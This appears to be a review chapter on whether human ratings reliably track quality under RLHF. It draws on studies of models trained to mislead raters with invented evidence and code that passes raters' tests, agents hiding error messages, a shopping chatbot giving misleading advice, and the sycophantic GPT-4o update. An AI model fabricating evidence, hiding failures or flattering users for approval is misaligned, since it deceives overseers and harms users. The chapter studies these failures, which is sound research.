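Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, returned to real human ratings and asked whether researchers could predict the start of the curve before training anything. They took existing texts that several people had rated and simulated optimisation by giving more weight to texts with high proxy scores. A text with proxy score $r$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{tr}$, so increasing $t$ shifts the weight towards the top scores. The average human rating under these weights shows what the optimisation would achieve.

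For small amounts of optimisation, the gain in human ratings is approximately

$$A\sqrt{K}+BK,\qquad A=\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_J$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and human ratings and $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. The coefficient $B$ describes how the curve bends. When it is negative, the gains are starting to level off, and the formula has the same form as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.5, a $K$ of 0.1 should raise human ratings by about 0.22 standard deviations, before the correction for the bend.

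Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the texts and tested the forecast on the rest. For SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, they used one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the other raters as the human verdict. At a $K$ of 0.1, the average human rating rose by 0.215 points, and the forecast was off by 0.017 on average. A forecast without the bend was off by 0.031. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy, human ratings rose by only 0.068 points, and the forecast was off by 0.012.

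Two proxies can have the same correlation with human judgements but different values of $B$, so the single correlation usually reported for a judge doesn't show how soon the gains will fade. Estimating $B$ takes at least two ratings per text. For 300 texts, this adds 300 judgements, far fewer than a human evaluation of many checkpoints would need.

But the method reweights existing texts, so it can't cover the unfamiliar responses that reinforcement learning produces. When Choi and colleagues trained a policy with DPO, it gained about half as much as ideal reweighting would have at the same divergence, and a second reward model, not people, measured that gain. The tested range is also narrow, ending at a $K$ of 0.1. Choosing the better of two responses already gives 0.19, and the summarisation policies of 2020 reached 250.

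## Experiments that check human approval against known answers

Most of the human studies described so far could not show whether the raters were right. On tasks with known answers, researchers can measure both how often raters approve a policy's responses and how often those responses are correct. If training raises approval but not correctness, the raters have mistakenly confirmed a gain.

### What a time limit costs

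One source of known answers is *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average 5,159 tokens. Writers read a whole passage and wrote questions with four possible answers, and three to five other people then answered them with no time limit. The majority answer, counting the writer's, became the correct one. The correct answers are therefore human judgments too, but they come from people who were told to read the passage carefully and paid extra for accuracy. When new readers answered a sample of 367 questions without a time limit, their majority answer matched the correct one 93.5% of the time.

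Pang and colleagues also gave each question to five workers who had 40 seconds to search the passage and 5 more to choose an answer. These workers got about half the questions right, judging by their average bonus of $1.03 per ten questions at $0.20 per correct answer. Guessing would have got a quarter right. On half of the questions, most of the timed workers failed to find the correct answer. On those questions, the majority answer among untimed readers was correct 89.1% of the time. Both groups came from the same pool of workers, so the time limit probably explains most of the difference.

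### Two tasks, three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reward training makes models better at getting people to approve wrong responses. They trained one model to answer QuALITY questions and another to solve programming problems from the APPS benchmark, and had people judge responses from before and after training.

| | Question answering | Programming |
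|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on examples | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, fine-tuned on examples |
| Response | One of two answers, with an argument for it | A Python program |
| Correct if | It picks the dataset's answer | It passes all the unit tests, 34 per problem on average |
| Raters | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering |
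| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Pay per verdict | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | $1 to $9, depending on accuracy and stated confidence |

Each comparison used 250 questions. Raters could consult the full passage, or write their own tests and run the program. They didn't know which model had produced a response, and nobody judged the same question twice. The researchers had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

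For question answering, the researchers ran separate experiments with two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts about answers with arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how raters worked. Because the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

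### More approval for wrong responses

In all three settings, approval rose substantially while correctness barely changed.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
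| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The last column gives the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong responses that raters approve:

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{wrong responses approved}}{\text{all wrong responses}}$$

Wen and colleagues calculated how often raters approved wrong answers. They included only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in question difficulty couldn't affect the rate. There were about 100 such questions per setting. With the task-specific reward, raters approved about 41 of 100 wrong answers before training and about 65 afterwards. With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the increase is roughly 11 to 38 percentage points.

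A higher false positive rate can make a model appear to improve when its accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers both before and after training, and raters approve 70 of the right ones each time. If they approve 41 of the wrong answers before training and 65 after, approval rises from 55.5% to 67.5%. A developer who saw only the approval rate would report a 12-point gain, even though the share of approved answers that are wrong had risen from 37% to 48%.

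The published figures also show where the extra approval went. If $a$ is the approval rate, $e$ the raters' error rate and $c$ the share of correct responses, then the share of all responses that are wrong but approved is

$$\frac{a+e-c}{2}$$

This works because $a+e$ counts wrongly approved responses twice and every correct response once. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that restates the result. Approval rose by 9.4 points and the error rate by 7.4, so wrongly approved answers rose by 9.3 points and accounted for nearly all of the additional approval.

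### How the wrong responses got through

The raters were no less careful with the trained model. In question answering, they used the full three minutes for both models. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

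Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more plausibly. It supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The starting model's errors were often obvious, for instance when it argued for one answer and then for the other. Raters can easily see such contradictions without consulting the passage, but checking a quotation takes time.

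The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the code tended to pass. One of the model's programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first one, so the rater approved the worse program.

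Raters also became more confident in some of their wrong verdicts, but those figures are hard to interpret. The programming raters earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities. They counted "unsure" as a rejection, so some of the rise in false approvals may come from raters who moved from "unsure" to mild agreement.

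As a control, the researchers trained models on the known answers and had people judge the responses to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. This shows that how much reinforcement learning misleads raters depends on the reward. For question answering, though, the control reward depended only on the chosen answer, so it didn't encourage persuasive arguments. Raters found the arguments weak and often chose "unsure". The control therefore can't show what would happen if a reward for good arguments also accurately reflected correctness.

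### What the reward model and the policy could not see

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They had planned to build on the experiment but found two problems in its question-answering code.

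First, the reward models were not given the story during training. They received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's response, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The original paper does not discuss this choice, though a list of training inputs in its appendix leaves out the story.

The second problem is that the policy saw only the beginning of the story, because the code imposed a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to settle the question. The researchers report no human check of these judgements, but the estimate is plausible given how much text was missing.

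If it is right, correctness had little room to rise. A policy that answered correctly whenever it had enough text, and guessed otherwise, would have been right about 56 or 57% of the time, and the original policy started at about 52%. But it could always raise its reward by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the policy settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it in about 98% of its answers. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time. These models' answers evidently did not depend on the stories.

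The programming experiment has milder versions of the problem. Its code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense code, which would help explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read.

### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can process much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that don't appear in the story.

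Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. The post's appendix instead describes a rise from 36% to 70% during training. 36% is below chance for questions with two possible answers, probably because some early responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. Either way, the policy became much more accurate, whereas accuracy in the original had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers ran an *ablation*, which repeats an experiment with one component removed. They kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories were necessary for the large gain. However, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in the original experiment.

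Chandna and colleagues conclude from this that the reward hacking had already disappeared. But they define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, and accuracy in the original fell by only about two points. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the model could still be arguing more persuasively for guesses. Their summary also attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing and shortened stories, but restoring those faults in the ablation didn't bring the hacking back, so the older model or the prompts must have contributed too.

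The rerun covered only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward, which produced the rise in false approvals from 41.0% to 65.1%, was also missing the story, but nobody has corrected the fault and retrained the model. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which limited what the team could try.

Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study. The rerun therefore shows that a policy with the full story can learn to answer correctly, but not how often people would approve its remaining mistakes. If the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers that raters approved would fall from about 24 to about 20 in every 100 responses, even though each wrong answer would be harder to spot.

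### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues answer these points in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They say they left out the story deliberately, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They never instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception, and they argue that a flawed reward doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. They also point out that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones.

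The reply is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes can still look up a quoted sentence, while a reward model without the passage can't check anything. The people whose verdicts were used for the task-specific reward also had no time limit in their instructions. The reward models were therefore considerably worse informed than the raters they stood in for, and with the stories shortened, the policy could gain little reward by being honest. Some developers may train models under such conditions, but the experiment can't show what happens when they take more care.

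The critique doesn't affect the raters' measured error rates, because those don't depend on how the responses were produced. People judged real responses under reasonable conditions, with money at stake, and their judgments were checked against known answers. Before any reward training, they approved 41 to 47% of the wrong answers and 30% of the wrong programs. Those rates are probably higher than for ordinary mistakes, at least in question answering, where the wrong option was the one that earlier readers had found most tempting. The experiment also shows that raters can approve more wrong answers after the model's reward training, even when they try just as hard. We don't know how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, but Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is plausible.

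The critique affects the programming result less than the other two, since most problem descriptions were complete. But the reward imitated the raters' habit of running a couple of simple tests, so the policy was trained on nearly the same check that the raters later applied. The same thing happens when similar crowdworkers supply both the training data and the evaluation.

### When raters learn the outcome later

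Another experiment supports the point about missing information and doesn't depend on the disputed code. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot has the facts about three products, and the shopper has to ask it for them. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, can't tell whether the chatbot's claims about which ones have it are true.

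The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on simulated shoppers' feedback. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated shopper had found out whether the purchase met the requirement. Two hundred people then used the chatbots, half using each version.

The researchers measured the true value of the advice by what people bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

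| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Participants' immediate ratings of the two chatbots differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.23 to 0.33, so an ordinary evaluation would have found them equal. Once participants knew the facts, they clearly preferred the second chatbot.

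The study compares two trained models but has no human ratings of the starting model, so it doesn't directly show a false gain during training. Simulations with another model did show a false gain, with simulated shoppers' satisfaction rising steadily as training on immediate ratings continued, while the true value of the advice fell.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically analyses the incentive to hide errors from raters. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of its work. The agent can hide error messages, so a clean log may mean that the installation succeeded or that it failed and the error was hidden. Suppose the rater values a success at 1 and a visible failure at 0, and thinks that one clean log in ten hides a failure. The rater then values a clean log at 0.9, so an agent whose installation has failed gains 0.9 by hiding the error. If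 the rater were suspicious enough of clean logs, the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors.

The same analysis covers the opposite error, in which an agent does worse work to avoid looking bad. If a rater underestimates good work because they see too little of it, the agent may divert effort from the task to proving that it succeeded.

### Experts checking an automated judge

Some evaluations ask people to verify an automated judge's verdict instead of forming their own. *EduPanel* (2026), which tests an automated judge of teaching videos, measured how well experts do this by planting errors in the judge's output. The experts disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors (51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives) and with 10% of the correct outputs.

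Noticing an error also did little to change the experts' own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings when the judge's output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. A protocol that uses only the final ratings could therefore miss the experts' doubts about the judge.

### Short summaries

Wen and colleagues' question-answering results should apply only partly to the Reddit summaries used to test AdvPO and contrastive rewards. A QuALITY passage has roughly 3,900 words, so a rater who has three minutes and reads 250 words a minute can read about a fifth of it. Raters can usually read a whole Reddit post in that time, so they can check every claim in a summary if they choose to.

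But people don't always check every claim. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful to their source or not. Under a strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers suspected that people approve a summary if most of it is right, and had five language models check each sentence separately. In two of the collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the strict rule, with all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five.

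They then looked for summaries that people had approved but in which all five models objected to at least one sentence. An annotator checked the disputed sentences against the source in up to 25 of these summaries per collection.

| Collection | Sentences per summary | Human-approved summaries with a sentence all five models rejected | Rejected sentences the annotator confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
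| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of approved summaries that contained a confirmed error. It ranges from under 2% for AggreFact-CNN to about 31% for AggreFact-Other, which has the shortest summaries, so short summaries don't guarantee careful checking. Some of the errors are trivial, especially in HaluEval, where some summaries include text from website menus. The estimate also leaves out any error that at least one of the five models missed.

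These percentages are shares of the approved summaries, not of the wrong ones, so they aren't false positive rates and can't be compared directly with the 65.1% for question answering. They do show that people overlook errors even with the source in front of them, as a hurried rater might overlook the word "illegally" in the summary of the tenant's post.

The errors that raters overlook, like an automated judge's errors, distort a comparison between two policies mainly when they don't cancel out. Suppose an old and a new policy each make an unsupported claim in 20 of 100 summaries. If raters miss 8 of the old policy's errors and 14 of the new policy's, they will count 12 errors from the old policy and 6 from the new one, and wrongly report an improvement in accuracy. No one has measured whether reward training changes the proportion of errors that raters miss in Reddit summaries. To find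 out, researchers could have people check every sentence in a sample of summaries from both policies, with no time limit, and compare the results with the original raters' verdicts.

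## Giving raters critiques written by a model

A model can help raters by pointing out possible flaws before they decide. People still decide every case, unlike in the 2024 protocol. Good critiques can help raters catch errors, but raters may also accept the model's mistakes if a critique is persuasive.

### From suggested flaw to verdict

A typical procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, the critic, reads the prompt, any source text and the response, and writes several critiques, each naming one possible flaw.
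2. The software removes duplicates and shows the rest to the rater beside the response.
3. The rater checks each critique, keeps or edits the valid ones, rejects the others, and adds any flaws the critic missed.
4. The rater scores the response or chooses between two responses.

The method depends on flaws being easier to check than to find. If the critique is that the tenant's post never calls the landlord's conduct illegal, even a hurried rater can confirm this by rereading a few lines.

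Researchers can measure the benefit of critiques by counting the flaws that raters report, but the count also rises if raters accept false critiques. Researchers can instead plant a known flaw in a response and check whether raters find it. The most direct measure is the accuracy of raters' final verdicts on responses of known quality, including good ones.

### Flaws in topic-based summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI model to write summaries and to criticise them. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The main experiment used texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens and three summaries per question. The model wrote one summary, and one person wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that was hard to spot.

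Six labellers worked on each question, so that one labeller judged each summary with critiques and another judged it without. They had no time limit. Assisted labellers saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could copy a critique into their answer with one click and edited only 15.3% of those they used.

Labellers who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't, and took about the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the assisted labellers also found more major and critical ones.

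| Summaries | Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Labeller reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Written by the model | Average rating, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberately misleading | Labeller found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Deliberately misleading | Share of reported flaws that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Deliberately misleading | Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

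The planted flaws give the stronger evidence, because the people who wrote them knew in advance what was wrong. The 18-point improvement has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points, and assisted labellers still missed more than half of these flaws. Invalid objections also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Nobody had an independent list of flaws in the model's own summaries, so some of the rise from 54% to 78% may come from false or trivial objections. In one published sample, the model produced five critiques of an answer, all about the same misspelled word, and two proposed a wrong correction.

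Saunders and colleagues had first tried assistance on comparisons, the task that most evaluations of trained policies use. They measured accuracy against the combined verdict of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but the model's critiques gave only a small improvement that could have been chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but not that they help people pick the better of two summaries.

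### Code review with CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and rated critiques of the altered program. Because they knew about at least one bug, they could tell whether a critique had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used it to train a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT.

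In the main comparison with people, the researchers used programs in which an earlier rater had found a clear problem. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed them, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Assisted reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments filled in. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. Other contractors then compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

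| Reviewer | Preferred to a person alone | Coverage of severe problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The two preference rates are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of about 2.4 points. People contributed mainly by removing false claims. At the same rate of false claims, people working with CriticGPT covered more real problems than CriticGPT did alone.

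OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time" and that the company was starting to add similar models to its RLHF labelling. The 60% is how often contractors preferred the assisted review, not how often assisted people judged code correctly. Every program reviewed had a known problem, so the comparison can't measure how often critiques lead people to reject correct code.

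McAleese and colleagues measured accuracy directly in a smaller experiment. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a competition problem, and could not run the code. Critiques from an early critic model did not significantly improve their accuracy. The problems were so hard that the researchers had to generate many programs to find correct ones, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the incorrect ones.

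The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT responses that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Where it reported a problem, people who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% figure covers only responses in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some people may also have accepted a false critique.

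### Factual claims and the effect of a verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that raters given a persuasive explanation with an answer may always defer to the model. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested how much this deference depends on what raters see. Their raters checked single sentences from the Gemini chatbot against the web, and the researchers had reliable labels for every sentence.

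An AI fact-checker searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. One group of raters worked without it, and nine other groups saw different parts of its output. The results below cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
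|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than without help |

Only the search results and quotations raised accuracy overall. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they lowered accuracy enough to cancel the benefit. A critique usually contains a conclusion and an argument for it, so it may carry the same risk. A critic that quotes the relevant passage and lets the rater draw the conclusion might be safer.

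The benefit also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and the full output with confidence scores made raters less accurate. Developers therefore can't assume that help that worked for new raters will work for experienced ones.

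*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less damage when raters saw two candidate answers. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on 46 difficult items that the model got right and by 5.3 points on 76 that it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Debate is another way to keep one argument from dominating. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after AI assistance. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two models argued opposite sides, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single AI adviser. Jain and colleagues found that debate neither helped nor misled their raters, but they had not trained their model to argue both sides. Their debate group also had twice as much text to read as any other group, so many raters may have ignored it.

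*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate substantially helped people judge factual claims. Among AI judges not given human-like prior beliefs, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, and it made Claude Sonnet 4 and the open models less accurate. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that assistance tested on language models will affect human raters in the same way.

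### Comparing assisted and unassisted raters

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared raters with and without help on 3,957 items with known answers, including factual questions, unsafe plans and conversations in which a model might be lying. One group saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. Another worked through subtasks that Gemini had prepared and often completed. In each group, they took the most common answer among three raters.

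| Type of help | Change in accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | −0.8 points | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | +2.0 points | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

Raters' accuracy fell where the model was wrong, which suggests that they often adopted its conclusions instead of using its help only to notice real errors. Showing Sonnet's group several possible answers in random order did little to prevent this. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

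Whether help raises accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If it is right on a share $a$ of items, and help adds $g$ points to raters' accuracy on those items but costs $l$ points on the others, the overall change is

$$a\,g-(1-a)\,l$$

This is positive only if $a$ exceeds $l/(g+l)$. With the changes in the table, Sonnet had to be right on at least 69% of items and was right on 65%. Gemini had to be right on at least 56% and was right on about 63%.

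Shi and colleagues collected the groups' answers in separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also corrected two data-handling mistakes that would have distorted the comparison. On one dataset, the unassisted group had about seven answers per question and the assisted groups about three, which gave the unassisted majority vote an unfair advantage. On another, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their format, but less than 0.1% of the subtask group's.

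A sound test would randomly assign raters to work with or without critiques and collect the same number of verdicts per item from each group. Both groups would have the same sources and time limit, and the items would include both good and flawed responses. The researchers would report raters' accuracy separately for items where the critique was right and items where it was wrong.

### When the critic shares the reward model's errors

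Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better check on a reward score. Suppose that training has not improved a policy, but the reward model prefers the new policy's response in all 100 pairs. The new response is really better in 50 pairs and worse in the other 50. A critic with the same preferences as the reward model could affect raters as follows:

| Raters | New response preferred when it is better | New response preferred when it is worse | Accuracy | Net win rate |
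|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 0 points |
| With critiques | 48 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 82% | +28 points |

The critiques make raters slightly more accurate but create a false gain of 28 points, because the remaining errors now mostly favour the new policy.

The critic and the reward model can easily share errors. McAleese and colleagues started ChatGPT, CriticGPT and their reward models from the same pretrained model. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the critic also wrote a third of the summaries, so it could fail to recognise its own mistakes.

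Developers can measure this loss of independence with the *excess joint error* that Shi and colleagues use:

$$C=P(\text{both wrong})-P(\text{rater wrong})\times P(\text{model wrong})$$

$C$ is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same items. When $C$ is used to check a reward score, "model" should mean the reward model, even if a different model writes the critiques. In the invented example, $C$ is 0 without critiques. With critiques, the rater and the reward model are both wrong on 16% of pairs, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were independent, so $C$ is 7 percentage points. In the study by Shi and colleagues, where the raters' errors are compared with Sonnet's own, the published figures imply that $C$ rose from about 9 to 14 percentage points when raters saw Sonnet's possible answers.

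A critic from another developer may share fewer errors with the reward model, but only a test can show this. The test should include responses from the trained policy, since training may have made the shared errors more common. During the evaluation, the developer can also have some raters judge a random sample of pairs without critiques. If the policy's lead is larger with critiques, the critic may have exposed real flaws in the baseline's responses or passed on the reward model's bias. The developer needs items with known answers to tell which.

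## Released chatbots whose scores and human judgements diverged

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had done well in automated tests and in trials with users. That month, researchers reported that AI companies could inflate their scores on Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking based on public votes. Cases like these show that human approval can mislead developers outside the laboratory, but they do not show how often, because companies seldom publish detailed accounts of successful updates and unnoticed failures go unreported.

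### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and withdrew the GPT-4o update. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

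An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. A user asks whether to quit a job to sell hand-painted umbrellas, and the original reward scores a candid reply 0.2 points above a flattering one. One change shifts the comparison 0.15 points towards the flattering reply, and another shifts it 0.1 points. The candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but after both, the flattering reply scores 0.05 points higher.

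The buttons are an imperfect measure of satisfaction because most people can ignore them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are content with the replies and 2% of those 800 click thumbs-up, while 10% of the other 200 click thumbs-down. Measured approval is then 44% (16 of 36 clicks). If flattery makes the content users twice as likely to click, measured approval rises to 62% (32 of 52 clicks), though no more users are content.

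### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI checks a new model with offline evaluations (automated tests on fixed sets of prompts), safety tests, hands-on testing by experts, and A/B tests. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who have the old one.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The A/B tests, whose measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, seemed to show that people liked the update. Since training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks, one would expect the click results to improve whether or not the responses were better.

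Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

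*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) interprets the episode partly as ordinary overoptimisation. It suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks and that this model was too easy to exploit. That fits OpenAI's account, but the company published no reward curves or A/B figures, and its explanation is an early assessment. OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the click signal to isolate its effect.

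Lambert also asks whether the new version might have been a better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable mainly for personal reflection and debate. If so, the average approval rating could have been accurate for most conversations while hiding serious failures in the rest.

### Immediate approval, testers' judgement and later interests

"Human feedback" can refer to several kinds of evidence, and in this case they conflicted:

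| Human signal | Where it comes from | What it indicated about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Users' clicks, choices and continued use | Favourable |
| Trained testers' judgement | Experts who know how the company wants the model to behave | Some found the model slightly off |
| Users' later interests | What happens to people after they act on the responses | Unmeasured before launch; OpenAI later cited risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance |

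A person who wants reassurance about a bad plan may sincerely prefer a response that gives it. Their approval then shows what they liked but doesn't reliably show whether the advice helped. The RLHS experiment had found the same gap in the laboratory, where shoppers rated two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought.

Ratings can also depend on whether the rater wrote the prompt. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2022 study of overoptimisation, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. An outside rater has less reason to enjoy praise for someone else's business idea. But outside raters also know less about what the user needs, so replacing users' ratings with theirs would reduce sycophancy while making it harder to tell whether a response is useful to the user.

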